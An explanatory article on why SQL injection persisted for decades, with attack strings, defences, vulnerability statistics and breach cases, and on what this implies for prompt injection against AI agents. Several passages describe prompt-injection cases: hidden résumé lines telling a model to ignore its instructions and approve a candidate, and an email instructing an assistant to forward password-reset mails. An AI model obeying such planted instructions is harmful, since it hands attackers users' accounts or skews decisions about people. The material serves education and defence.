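# Why SQL injection persisted for decades and what it predicts for the security of AI agents

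## What are SQL injection, prompt injection and security debt?

SQL injection is an attack on software that keeps its records in a database. The attacker types text into an ordinary field, such as a search box or login form, and the database runs part of it as a command. Most websites and business systems send commands to their databases in SQL (Structured Query Language). A successful attacker can copy or delete records, log in as someone else and, on some systems, run programs on the database server. A hacker magazine published the technique in 1998, along with advice on preventing it. In 2025 SQL injection still ranked second on the yearly list of the most dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, an American non-profit organisation.

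Prompt injection is a newer attack, named after SQL injection, that targets language models. A sentence planted in a web page or an email can make a model that reads it act against the wishes of its developers or users. This was mostly a nuisance while models only wrote replies, but it became a security problem once companies connected models to mailboxes, files and databases and let them act. Websites had SQL injection flaws for decades after the fix was public, and it is unclear whether the systems now being built around language models will repeat that history.

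### A login form, attacked and repaired

Take a website that checks a name and a password. Anna types her name and the password rose22. The program has a half-written command with two gaps in it, puts her entries into the gaps and sends the database the result:

```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE name = 'anna' AND password = 'rose22'
```

The command looks up the id of any user whose name and password both match. If the database returns a row, the site logs Anna in. (A secure site stores a scrambled form of the password, but that doesn't affect what follows.) Only the single quotation marks separate Anna's text from the programmer's.

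An attacker who does not know the password types `anna' --` as the name and a random letter as the password. The program joins the pieces exactly as before:

```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE name = 'anna' --' AND password = 'x'
```

The attacker's quotation mark ends the name early. In most databases, two hyphens begin a comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, including the password check. It then looks up any user called anna, and the site logs the attacker in as her.

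MITRE's *CWE-89*, the standard catalogue entry for this weakness, includes a variant that works without an SQL comment. In the login form, the attacker would type `' OR 'a'='a` as the password, and the condition would become `name = 'anna' AND password = '' OR 'a'='a'`. Databases evaluate AND before OR, and the last comparison is always true, so the condition holds for every row and the database returns the whole table of users. If the database accepts several commands at once, the attacker can also append one that deletes the table.

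Cleaning the input is the obvious defense, but it is harder than it looks. A program cannot simply reject quotation marks because, as MITRE points out, names like O'Reilly contain them. It can "escape" each one, which means writing it in a special form that the database reads as a character and not as the end of the text. But the programmer must remember to do this, and get the rules right, everywhere outside text enters a command.

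A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, removes the need. The programmer writes the command with placeholders:

```
SELECT id FROM users
WHERE name = ? AND password = ?
```

The program first sends this to the database without Anna's entries. The database parses it, which means it works out from the grammar that it must look in the table of users and compare two columns with two values still to come. The program sends the values only after parsing is finished, so a quotation mark or a pair of hyphens inside a value has no more effect than any other character, and the programmer does not have to foresee the attack string. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a user named `anna' --`, finds nobody, and the login fails.

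A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a program that lets users choose which column to sort by needs some other check. MITRE also warns against moving the string-joining into a stored procedure, a routine kept on the database server, because a routine that assembles its command from pieces of text has the same flaw.

### The 1998 disclosure

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) is usually cited as the first public description of SQL injection. It appeared on 25 December 1998 in issue 54 of the online hacker magazine Phrack, and the attack was one of several holes it described in web software for Microsoft's Windows NT. The name rain.forest.puppy was a pseudonym of the security researcher Jeff Forristal. The Pwnie Awards, a set of prizes from the security community, credit him with the discovery.

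The article does not use the phrase "SQL injection". It describes piggybacking commands onto a website's own, which relied on Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepting several commands in one batch. The main example was a phone directory on a web page. IDC, one of Microsoft's page formats, automatically escaped any quotation mark a visitor typed by doubling it, which blocked the attack on a search by name. This did not protect a search by number, because numbers in SQL are written without quotation marks. The attacker did not need to close a quotation and could type a phone number, a space and a second command. Microsoft's other format, ASP, did not double quotation marks at all.

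So the article already contained a working demonstration of why escaping alone is a weak defence, along with most of the remedy. rain.forest.puppy advised readers to double quotation marks, to check that numbers were numbers and, best of all, to keep raw SQL out of web applications and pass the visitor's input as parameters to stored procedures. With MITRE's caveat about how people write those procedures, this is close to today's textbook advice.

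According to the article, a colleague reported the issue to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. The article gives only the author's side of this exchange. He had tested only one database product and asked readers to check whether Oracle and Informix had the same vulnerability.

### Agents, tools and tool servers

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a system in which the model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model calls it, such as one that sends an email, opens a file or queries a database. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) describes agent systems as capable of autonomous actions that affect real systems or environments, and lists hijacking among the risks.

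A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. The AI company Anthropic created MCP and, in December 2025, contributed it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation (2025), which hosts open-source projects. By July 2026 the protocol's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release notes from Model Context Protocol (2026). Automated systems download these kits repeatedly, so the figure indicates heavy use, not the number of agents.

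The Model Context Protocol documentation (2026) describes how a tool call works. The application that contains the model first requests a list of tools from each server it is connected to. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The application combines these lists and gives them to the model. When the model requests a tool, the application intercepts the request and routes it to the right server. The server runs the function, and the application adds the result to the model's conversation.

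Two security problems can arise in that loop. A tool server is ordinary software, and if its programmer joins the model's inputs into an SQL string, the server has the flaw that rain.forest.puppy described, which a parameterised query will fix. The other problem arises in the last step, when a web page or email fetched by a tool enters the same conversation as the user's instructions. Whoever wrote that page or email can try to give the model instructions too.

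### Prompt injection

The simplest example of prompt injection involves no tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then appends each candidate's CV. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may obey. This is indirect prompt injection because the candidate never accesses the recruiter's system and only writes something that the system will later process.

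OODA Loop's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés. Applicants Are Trying to Trick It* describes how Louis Taylor, a recruiter in Britain, found a line of white text at the bottom of an engineer's résumé telling ChatGPT to give the engineer a glowing review. Taylor noticed it only because he had turned all the text black.

How common prompt injection is depends on what one counts. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector over 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030 of them, about 1%. More than 90% of the flagged résumés hid only keywords, such as lists of skills, and contained no hidden instruction. Applicants were already hiding keywords to fool plain keyword searches in 2019, before screening by language model was common. Roughly 140 résumés, or 0.07% of the total,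 hid an instruction. That count is approximate because a manual check put the detector's precision at 86%.

Simon Willison, a programmer, proposed the term "prompt injection", after SQL injection, on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). A day earlier, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the directions and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt even when the prompt warned that such tricks might follow. Willison put a concatenated SQL query next to the translation prompt to show that in both cases a developer joins trusted and untrusted text into one string. The Economist, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Why AI systems might never be secure*, wrote that he and others coined the term independently. *Not what you've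 signed up for* (2023) gave the first systematic treatment of indirect prompt injection a few months after Willison (2022), with demonstrations on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems.

Many people now use "prompt injection" for any attempt to talk a chatbot out of its rules. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) objects that this is jailbreaking, a different problem, and that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both as an embarrassment for the model's vendor. His example shows why they should not. An attacker emails someone whose assistant can read and send mail, telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. If this works, the attacker can take over the victim's accounts, a more serious harm than the undeserved interview that a prompt injection in a CV can win.

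SQL injection and prompt injection share a cause, but David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a fix equivalent to the parameterised query.

### Security debt and the public catalogues

Security debt is the stock of exploitable flaws that systems now in use have because somebody built or connected them without the needed protection. It grows when people put new flawed systems into service or connect existing ones in a way that creates a flaw. It shrinks through repair, when someone corrects a flaw and keeps the system in use, or retirement, when the owner switches the system off. The comparison with financial debt is loose, because the people who saved effort by leaving out the protection are often not the people harmed by a breach.

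Suppose a shop has a website from 2004 whose login form builds SQL queries by joining strings. In 2010 the shop hires a developer who uses parameterised queries for everything. The new pages add nothing to the security debt, but the login form stays vulnerable until someone rewrites it or the shop closes the site. A good fix can therefore be universal in new code while the existing debt hardly shrinks. The debt also doesn't grow when a researcher reports a flaw, because the flaw already existed.

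The definition includes connecting because of agents. A user can link a tool that reads private files to one that fetches web pages without writing code, and Willison complains that MCP encourages this mixing of tools from different sources. Each tool may be secure by itself, but together they expose the private files to instructions planted in a web page.

The total stock also differs from prevalence, the average number of flaws of a given class per system in use. If the number of websites doubles and the new ones have half as many flaws each as the old, prevalence falls by a quarter while the stock grows by half. The hireEZ résumés show a similar pattern for attacks. In one of the two sets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the share with hidden text fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025, but the estimated monthly number of such résumés rose because more people were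 applying.

Nobody can inspect every system in use, so most of the evidence on security debt comes from public catalogues. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record is a numbered public entry for one known vulnerability in one product. The vulnerability gets one record whether the product is installed on ten servers or a million. A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) class is a type of weakness that can occur in any number of products. SQL injection is CWE-89 and prompt injection is CWE-1427. MITRE runs both schemes. According to its entry for CWE-89, attackers in 2008 compromised a large number of web servers with a single string of text that worked against many different programs.

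The National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and standard labels for the affected products to CVE records. The known exploited list, or KEV, is the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. It is far shorter than the full CVE list, because most CVE records contain no evidence that anyone attacked the flaw.

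## Has SQL injection declined, and what do the counts measure?

Two security bodies give opposite impressions of how common SQL injection is. In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is now rare in websites because a decade of breaches led to better defaults. The same month, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third in 2024. That list was still the latest in late October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

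David C and MITRE can both be right. David C is describing what a tester would find on a typical website, while MITRE counts new reports about software products of every kind. The number of reports can rise even as the flaw becomes rarer, because people write more software and more researchers examine it. But David C gives no figures for the peak or for the fall since, and a count of reports doesn't measure either. The best evidence that the flaw is now uncommon comes from tests of web applications, but there is less of it than one would expect for such a well-known problem.

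### Reports from 1998 to 2009

In *Quo Vadis?*, Scholte, Balzarotti and Kirda (2011) examined whether years of advice to developers had reduced the two best-known web flaws, SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker's text run as program code in another visitor's browser. They started with the 39,081 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database for 1998 to 2009. Its dates were not good enough to build a timeline, so they took disclosure dates from a second catalogue and dropped the 1,301 entries it did not contain. Of the rest, 4,810 concerned SQL injection and 5,222 cross-site scripting.

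Many entries had no CWE label, so the researchers also searched the descriptions for the words "SQL injection". In an extended version of the study, *Have things changed now?* (2012), they read 324 of the SQL injection entries by hand and found only seven that did not belong. They could not measure how many SQL injection entries they had missed.

They expected the number of reports to follow a bell curve, with a slow start while few people knew of the attack, a steep rise as researchers studied it, and a fall as developers adopted the countermeasures. As expected, there were very few reports until 2004 and then a steep rise through 2006. But the number in 2009 was about the same as in 2006, more than a decade after rain.forest.puppy had published most of the remedy.

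Perhaps developers had fixed the easy flaws, and the later reports described subtler ones. To test this, Scholte and colleagues collected published examples of attacks on 2,632 of the vulnerabilities. They classed an SQL injection example as complex if it showed signs of dodging a filter, such as a comment placed in the middle of a keyword or a quotation mark written in code. Most examples were simple, and in most cases the plainest possible string was enough. Complex SQL injection examples became slightly more common, which the researchers took as a first sign that some developers were adopting defences, though inadequate ones. The extended study also checked whether attackers increasingly needed special conditions, such as an account on the site, and found no significant change. Most of the flaws were therefore in programs with no defence at all. (Why developers still left it out is a separate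 question, which the next section takes up.)

The second hypothesis was that popular applications had become safer and the new reports concerned obscure ones. The researchers counted an application as popular if it or its vendor had a Wikipedia article. They found SQL injection flaws reported in 328 popular and 2,693 unpopular applications, and the reports shifted towards the unpopular ones over time. Cross-site scripting reports showed no such shift, so they did not accept the hypothesis for web flaws in general.

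The shift for SQL injection has two possible causes. Makers of well-known software may have cleaned up their code, or researchers may have started examining thousands of small programs that nobody had looked at before. The study could not separate the two because it counted only applications with a reported flaw, not all the applications that existed. It did establish that reports grew because more applications were affected, most of them with a single report each.

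The third hypothesis was that each application was becoming more secure as it aged. The researchers read the change logs of the ten open-source applications with the most reports, including WordPress and Joomla, to find which version introduced each flaw. Of 52 SQL injection flaws, 20 had been there since the first release and 32 arrived later (the extended study revised this to 22 and 30). The developers of these heavily scrutinised programs were still introducing flaws as they added features.

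SQL injection flaws present at first release took an average of two years to find, compared with 4.33 years for cross-site scripting flaws. SQL injection may be easier to find, according to the study, because a program accesses its database in fewer places. Two years is probably an underestimate, since the average excludes flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study.

The extended study contains one hint of improvement. Scholte and colleagues found that the time between successive reports about the same application increased slightly after 2007. Their data end in 2009, so the data cannot confirm or refute a peak around 2010. Reports stayed level for at least three years when the researchers had expected a decline.

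### How MITRE computes the ranking

MITRE based its 2025 list on 39,080 CVE records published between 1 June 2024 and 1 June 2025 (*2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology*, 2025), about as many as Scholte and colleagues had for twelve years. Helme (2026), who runs a web security company, counted the records of each type in MITRE's raw data and found 3,758 for SQL injection and 7,303 for cross-site scripting. These counts are approximate, since his figures for all 25 types add up to about 4% less than MITRE's total.

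SQL injection therefore made up a little under 10% of the year's records, compared with almost 13% of the dated entries from 1998 to 2009. That drop doesn't show that SQL injection became less common, because the percentage also falls when people report more flaws of other kinds. One recent year had more than three-quarters as many SQL injection records as the whole period from 1998 to 2009.

MITRE turns the counts into a ranking with a short formula:

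```
frequency = (records of this type - fewest of any type)
            / (most of any type - fewest of any type)

severity  = (average severity of this type - lowest severity)
            / (highest severity - lowest severity)

score     = frequency x severity x 100
```

The severity figures come from CVSS, a standard scale that runs up to 10. Cross-site scripting has the most records, so its frequency is 1. If the rarest type has only one or two records, SQL injection has a frequency of about 0.51. Missing authorisation, where a program fails to check whether a user may do something, has 2,190 records and a frequency of about 0.30. Cross-site request forgery, which tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a request, has only 1,682 records and a frequency of 0.23. It still ranks third, ahead of missing authorisation in fourth, so its average severity must be high enough to outweigh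 its lower frequency.

The formula does not include how many people use the affected product or whether anyone has attacked it. MITRE calls the frequency term "prevalence", but it is a count of records, not an average per system in use.

SQL injection's rise from third to second place also needs careful interpretation. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) reports that SQL injection gained almost 1,000 records in a year and cross-site scripting gained more than 3,000. It attributes such increases mainly to overall growth in CVE records, and partly to changes in scoring and labelling.

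One of those changes affected out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data outside the memory set aside for it. Earlier lists had merged many narrow types of weakness into broader ones, and the 2025 list counted them separately. Out-of-bounds write lost two subtypes this way and fell from second in 2024 to fifth. With both added back, it would have about 1,840 records, still only half as many as SQL injection, so the new counting method probably does not by itself explain why it fell below SQL injection.

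### The flaws that attackers used

Of the 3,758 SQL injection records, four were on the known exploited list. So were 20 of the 748 records for OS command injection, in which the attacker's text runs as a command to the operating system instead of the database. An OS command injection record was about 25 times as likely to be on the list as a SQL injection record.

MITRE also ranks exploited weaknesses separately, using the same formula. SQL injection was eighth in *2024 KEV Insights* but fell out of the top ten a year later in *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), which covers 182 exploited records. Only four of those records involve SQL injection, so the change could easily be chance.

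MITRE offers several possible reasons why the two rankings differ. Code-scanning tools find some types of flaw easily, which produces many reports. Attackers prefer flaws that let them run their own programs, and defenders notice some kinds of attack more readily than others. The first two reasons fit SQL injection well. Scanners have checked for it for years, and an attacker who wants to take over a whole server can usually do so more directly through OS command injection.

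The four records do not mean that SQL injection has become harmless, because the known exploited list contains only flaws with a CVE record, and those are mostly in distributed products. If a retailer writes its own website and leaves a flaw in the login form, that flaw will normally never get a record, even if an attacker copies the whole customer database. David C was writing about websites, and both of MITRE's rankings leave out much of their code.

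Attackers still exploit old types of flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which maintains the known exploited list, found that 41.5% of the entries belong to types that have been in the Top 25 nearly every year since 2019 (reported in Zorz, 2026, *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes*). CISA counts injection flaws among the persistent causes, but that group includes OS command injection, so we can learn little about SQL injection specifically from the figure.

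### Who files the records

The organisations authorised to issue CVE numbers include software makers such as Microsoft, which mainly cover their own products. Others are security companies that look for flaws in other people's software, and these now account for a large share of the records. Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted 48,185 records in 2025, in an analysis published by the technology news site The Stack. Patchstack, which reviews plugins for the website software WordPress, issued 7,007 of them, the most of any organisation, while Microsoft was sixth. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026) reports that Patchstack and a similar company, Wordfence, together issued 10,474 records, or 21.7% of the total.

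According to Jericho's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (2026), these two companies gained the right to issue records in June 2021. The yearly total rose from 26,235 in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021, then fell by 591 in 2022. A sudden change in how carefully developers write code is unlikely to explain this pattern. WordPress reports have kept growing since then. Wordfence's *2024 Annual WordPress Security Report* (2025) lists 8,223 vulnerabilities published in 2024, about 68% more than in 2023. WordPress keeps its content in an SQL database, so a carelessly written plugin can have the same flaw as the login form described earlier.

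Small projects written in PHP, a common language for websites, add more records. One record from October 2025, reproduced in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns SQL injection in the customer list of Beauty Parlour Management System. Jericho describes researchers "farming" CVE numbers from hobby software that no business is likely to use. An author republishes a program for a different purpose, with a new appearance but 99% of the code unchanged. Researchers can then request a new CVE number for the same flaw in each copy, and nobody in the CVE system checks for duplicates.

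Jericho estimates that at least 4,000 of the records published in 2025 do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. He wrote for Flashpoint, whose database, VulnDB, competes with the public one, so he has some reason to stress the public database's faults. But his complaint that it does not track disclosure dates matches a problem Scholte and colleagues ran into 15 years earlier. Without those dates, a rise in records during 2025 may partly reflect flaws disclosed years before.

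The count of SQL injection flaws could be too high or too low overall. Duplicates and hobby projects inflate it, while flaws in privately written websites hardly appear in it. A running total is even less useful as a sign of decline. By August 2026, a copy of MITRE's catalogue entry for SQL injection linked to 28,973 records, and that number would keep rising even if every developer switched to parameterised queries, as long as researchers kept finding old flaws.

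### The 2026 cut at the US database

Counts by type became harder to compare in April 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had aimed to analyse every CVE record in the National Vulnerability Database, but announced that from 15 April it would analyse only priority records (NIST, 2026). It still lists the others, labelled as not scheduled for analysis. It also set aside its backlog of unanalysed records published before 1 March 2026. That backlog never included flaws on the known exploited list, because NIST has always dealt with those first.

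The reason was the volume of submissions, which grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST told a conference, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The growth continued, and DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that the year's count had passed 66,000 records in September, already exceeding an industry forecast for the whole of 2026.

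This matters for trends because NIST's analysts also assigned many of the CWE labels. When they skip a record, it has a label only if the issuing organisation or another government programme supplies one. Issuers labelled 67% of the records in MITRE's data for the 2025 list, up from 53% a year earlier. A record with no severity score also drops out of MITRE's formula. A fall in SQL injection records after April 2026 could therefore mean only that fewer records are being labelled. The same problem affects counts of agent flaws, nearly all of which are recent.

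### Measures with a denominator

The counts so far leave out applications without the flaw. OWASP, a software security non-profit, comes closer to including them in its Top 10 list of risks to web applications. For OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), security companies contributed results from more than 2.8 million applications. For each type of weakness, OWASP asked how many applications the company had tested and how many had the weakness at least once. OWASP counts an application with four instances the same as one with 4,000, because automated tools list every instance of a flaw while human testers tend to list it once.

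The result is the share of applications with at least one SQL injection flaw. It is related to prevalence, the average number of flaws per application, but the two can move differently. Suppose 20 out of 100 applications have five flaws each and the rest have none. The share is 20% and the prevalence is one. If developers fix four of the five flaws in each affected application, prevalence falls to 0.2 but the share is still 20%. An attacker usually needs only one flaw, so the share is often the better guide to how many applications are open to attack.

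Injection led OWASP's list in 2010, 2013 and 2017, then came third in 2021 and fifth in 2025. These rankings are consistent with the decline that David C describes, but the latest drop is weak evidence for it. Injection fell because security misconfiguration and software supply chain failures moved above it, while it stayed between cryptographic failures and insecure design. Supply chain failures ranked high largely because of a survey of practitioners, since they have only a limited presence in the test data.

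The category also covers much more than SQL injection, since OWASP ranks 38 types of weakness together in it. OWASP describes these as ranging from cross-site scripting, which is high in frequency and low in impact, to SQL injection, which is low in frequency and high in impact. That supports David C's view that SQL injection is now rare, at least among tested applications. For scale, even broken access control, which OWASP ranks first, was found in an average of 3.73% of tested applications.

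SQL injection flaws are probably more common among all websites than among tested applications. The owners of tested applications have usually hired a security company or bought a scanning tool, and such owners are also more likely to use modern frameworks and fix what the tests find. A shop website from 2004 with a login form that nobody has touched for years is unlikely to be among the 2.8 million tested applications.

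### Matching the measure to the question

Someone who asks whether SQL injection has declined may have any of several questions in mind, and each needs its own measure.

| Question | Measure | Evidence on SQL injection |
|---|---|---|
| How many new flaws are people reporting? | CVE records per year | About 3,758 in the year to June 2025 (Helme), almost 1,000 more than the year before (MITRE) |
| Which types of flaw combine many reports with serious effects? | CWE Top 25 score | Second in 2025 (MITRE) |
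| Which flaws in distributed products do attackers use? | Known exploited list | Four records in the 2025 data (MITRE) |
| What share of applications has the flaw? | Tests of many applications | "Low frequency" among tested applications (OWASP) |
| How large is the security debt? | Prevalence multiplied by the number of systems in use | No reliable estimate |

A company deciding what to teach its programmers can reasonably use the Top 25, since the list reflects mistakes that developers still make. It should look at the known exploited list when deciding which of its installed products to patch first. Neither list is much help in judging whether the web as a whole is safer than it was in 2010.

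The existing evidence shows only that SQL injection is uncommon in web applications that somebody tests, and that reports were already shifting towards little-known software before 2010. We don't know how far the flaw has declined across all websites, or whether the total number of SQL injection flaws in use has fallen at all. To measure the decline across all websites, researchers would need to test comparable samples year after year, including neglected sites.

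## Why did SQL injection survive after its fix was known?

In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (March 2024), the US agencies CISA and the FBI were still urging senior executives at software companies to order a formal review of their code for SQL injection flaws and have developers switch to parameterised queries. They wrote that the industry had known how to eliminate these flaws at scale for decades, and pointed out that MySQL, a popular open-source database, introduced prepared statements in 2004.

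That date comes from the notes for a test version of 28 June 2004, and it applies only to MySQL. rain.forest.puppy had recommended parameters to users of Microsoft's database in 1998, but MySQL programmers had to rely on escaping for another five and a half years. The delay may excuse some old code, but it can't explain flaws that programmers introduced in 2010 or 2020.

At least six other causes contributed. Some led programmers to keep writing vulnerable code, some kept old vulnerable code in use, and some mainly increased the damage each flaw could do.

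### The unsafe way was the easy way

A parameterised query protects only the command that uses it. An application with 200 queries needs 200 correct decisions, and one lapse can expose the whole database. The database cannot detect the lapse, because a command assembled from pieces by a program looks the same as one written out in full by a programmer. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem either, because the login form described earlier still lets Anna in and turns away people who mistype their passwords.

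Many programmers may never have learned the safe way to write queries. *A UK Case Study on Cybersecurity Education and Accreditation* (2019) describes an analysis of the seven database textbooks used at 44 of the top 50 US computer science departments. Five of the books, used by 30 of the departments, did not mention SQL injection, two decades after its disclosure. The more popular of the other two had a seriously flawed discussion of it. Lecturers can teach what the textbook omits, so this is only indirect evidence of what students learned.

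Other programmers learned from web tutorials. *Leveraging Flawed Tutorials for Seeding Large-Scale Web Vulnerability Discovery* (Unruh, Shastry and colleagues, 2017) examined the first five Google results for each of six phrases, such as "php search form". Of these 30 tutorials, six had code vulnerable to SQL injection and three had code vulnerable to cross-site scripting.

They then searched 64,415 PHP projects on GitHub for similar code. To do this, they turned each vulnerable snippet into a template that kept its structure and the path the data took through it, but ignored variable names and the wording of the query. The search produced 820 matches, which the researchers checked by hand. They found 117 vulnerabilities, about 80% of them SQL injection. Eight of the 117 were copies of code from a single SQL tutorial on Google's first page of results.

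Those eight flaws are the only firm evidence of copying, and all were in little-known projects. The other 109 resemble tutorial code, but two programmers can easily write the same three lines independently. The total is also a poor measure of how common SQL injection was, because the search missed any flaw with a different structure, even one with an extra line in the middle.

GitHub users can give a project a star to show interest. The search found about two flaws per thousand projects with fewer than ten stars, and 0.3 per thousand projects with ten or more. Unruh and colleagues noticed that the better-known projects mostly used newer PHP interfaces to MySQL, while the vulnerable tutorials used an older function that takes the whole command as one string, with no separate place for the values. This could explain the lower rate in the most popular projects, but it fits less well with those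 that had four to nine stars, which had as many flaws per project as the least known ones.

Scholte and colleagues' finding that most exploits were simple also fits this cause, which has the best evidence of the six. It is also the one frameworks and libraries address by making the safe way automatic.

### What a placeholder cannot do

Programmers who know about parameterised queries sometimes find that they don't work. Suppose a shop lets visitors choose whether to sort its products by name or by price. The obvious safe version is:

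```
SELECT name, price FROM products
ORDER BY ?
```

If the program sends `price` as the value, the database treats it as text, not a column name. Every product then has the same sorting value, so the visitor's choice has no effect. Some databases reject the command instead. The quickest workaround is to insert the visitor's choice directly into the command, which makes SQL injection possible again.

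An attacker can exploit this flaw even if the page never displays secret data. Instead of a column name, the attacker sends an expression that sorts the products by price if the administrator's password begins with "a" and by name if it doesn't. The order of the products shows whether the guess was right, and a program can repeat the test with other characters and positions until it has the whole password.

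The remedy is a list of permitted choices:

```
allowed = {"name": "name", "price": "price"}
column  = allowed.get(choice, "name")
```

The program uses the visitor's text only to select an entry from this list, then puts that entry into the command. If the text matches no entry, the program sorts by name. The same method works for table names and for the choice between ascending and descending order.

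Searches cause a smaller difficulty. One tutorial that Unruh and colleagues reproduce searches for a title with `LIKE '%$title%'`, where the percent signs match any text before and after the visitor's words. A programmer might try to fix this with `'%?%'`, but a question mark inside quotation marks is an ordinary character. The programmer has to put the percent signs in the value instead.

Because of these gaps, even careful programmers keep some string-joining in their code, and a company can't simply ban it. But the gaps probably account for only a small share of the flaws. In every vulnerable SQL snippet that Unruh and colleagues print, the outside text stands where an ordinary value belongs, so a placeholder would have worked.

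### Forgotten pages at TalkTalk

The British telecoms company TalkTalk bought the UK business of a rival, Tiscali, in 2009. The purchase included three web pages that had access to a customer database. TalkTalk did not know the pages were still online when attackers found them six years later.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, published a history of the case, *TalkTalk cyber attack*. Between 15 and 21 October 2015, the attackers used SQL injection on the old pages to reach the personal details of 156,959 customers, including the bank account numbers and sort codes of 15,656. Staff noticed the attack on 21 October, after colleagues reported a slow network.

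TalkTalk had suffered two earlier SQL injection attacks, one on 17 July and another on 2 and 3 September. Nobody there responded, because nobody was monitoring the pages. The database software was also out of date. It had a bug that let the attackers bypass its access restrictions, although a fix had been available for more than three and a half years. The ICO fined TalkTalk £400,000, its largest fine at the time.

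Better training for TalkTalk's programmers would not have prevented this, because another company's programmers had written the pages. Someone had to discover that the pages existed, then rewrite them or switch them off. We don't know how much of the world's SQL injection is in code like this, because forgotten pages are hard to count.

### One flaw in a shared product

Organisations use MOVEit Transfer to send and receive files, many of them confidential. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop began stealing data through a SQL injection flaw in the program. TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations* identifies the flaw as CVE-2023-34362. Progress Software, which makes the program, released a patch on 31 May. The thefts had started by 27 May, so even a customer who installed the patch immediately could already have had everything on the server stolen.

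*Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, by the security company Emsisoft, counts 2,773 organisations and 95,788,491 people affected by 28 June 2024, based on official notifications, company statements and Clop's own website. The number of people is somewhat too high, because Emsisoft could not avoid counting some people more than once when several organisations had lost their data.

The count had grown from 2,095 organisations and 62 million people in an earlier Emsisoft tally. New victims kept appearing partly because many had never bought MOVEit themselves. Emsisoft describes organisations that hired a vendor, which used a contractor, which used a subcontractor, which used MOVEit. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 84% of the known victims were exposed through another company. Almost 40% were in education, where many institutions depend on the same few service providers. A college that had fixed every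 SQL injection flaw in its own systems could still have had its students' records stolen through one of those providers.

Shared products explain why SQL injection remained dangerous better than why it remained common. In one respect they are easier to fix, because Progress could write one patch for all its customers, whereas each privately written website needs its own.

### Who pays for a breach

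Software companies also had too little financial incentive to fix old queries. A company that reviews its old queries pays for the work now, while much of the loss from a breach would fall on its customers and the people whose data they hold. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. Buyers can't easily tell a safe product from an unsafe one, so a careful company can't charge more for its care. It will therefore spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

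CISA and the FBI made a version of this argument when they wrote that customers, the economy and national security were "bearing the brunt" of companies' decisions not to build security into products. In a note in *Secure by Design Alert* (2024), an editor for SANS, which trains security professionals, called SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability. The editor took its presence in important business products as a sign that pressure to ship quickly outweighs secure design.

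MOVEit fits this account well, since the people whose data Clop stole had no say in how Progress wrote its software. The breach at Heartland Payment Systems, an American company that processed card payments for more than 250,000 clients, is a harder case. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) summarises a workshop at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in August 2009, where the company's chief executive, Robert Carr, described the breach. The flaw was in a web form whose code was eight years old. Attackers used it to enter the corporate network in late 2007, then spent almost six months hiding their activity and trying to reach the separate network that handled payments. Once inside the payment network, they installed a program that copied card details passing through it.

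According to a court document cited in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Heartland Payment Systems*, attackers stole more than 130 million card numbers from Heartland and the grocery chain Hannaford combined. By May 2010 Heartland had recorded $139.4 million in expenses from the breach, more than three times its 2008 profit. These expenses included nearly $60 million for a settlement with Visa and more than $26 million in legal fees. Heartland reported a net loss of $51.8 million for 2009 and returned to profit the next year.

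So the company with the flaw did pay heavily. McCarthy Tétrault's *Heartland Security Breach* explains that the settlements with Visa and American Express covered card issuers' costs from the breach. Heartland therefore bore at least part of the cost to others. SecurityWeek reports that TalkTalk spent £60 million because of its attack, 150 times its fine, and lost over 100,000 customers.

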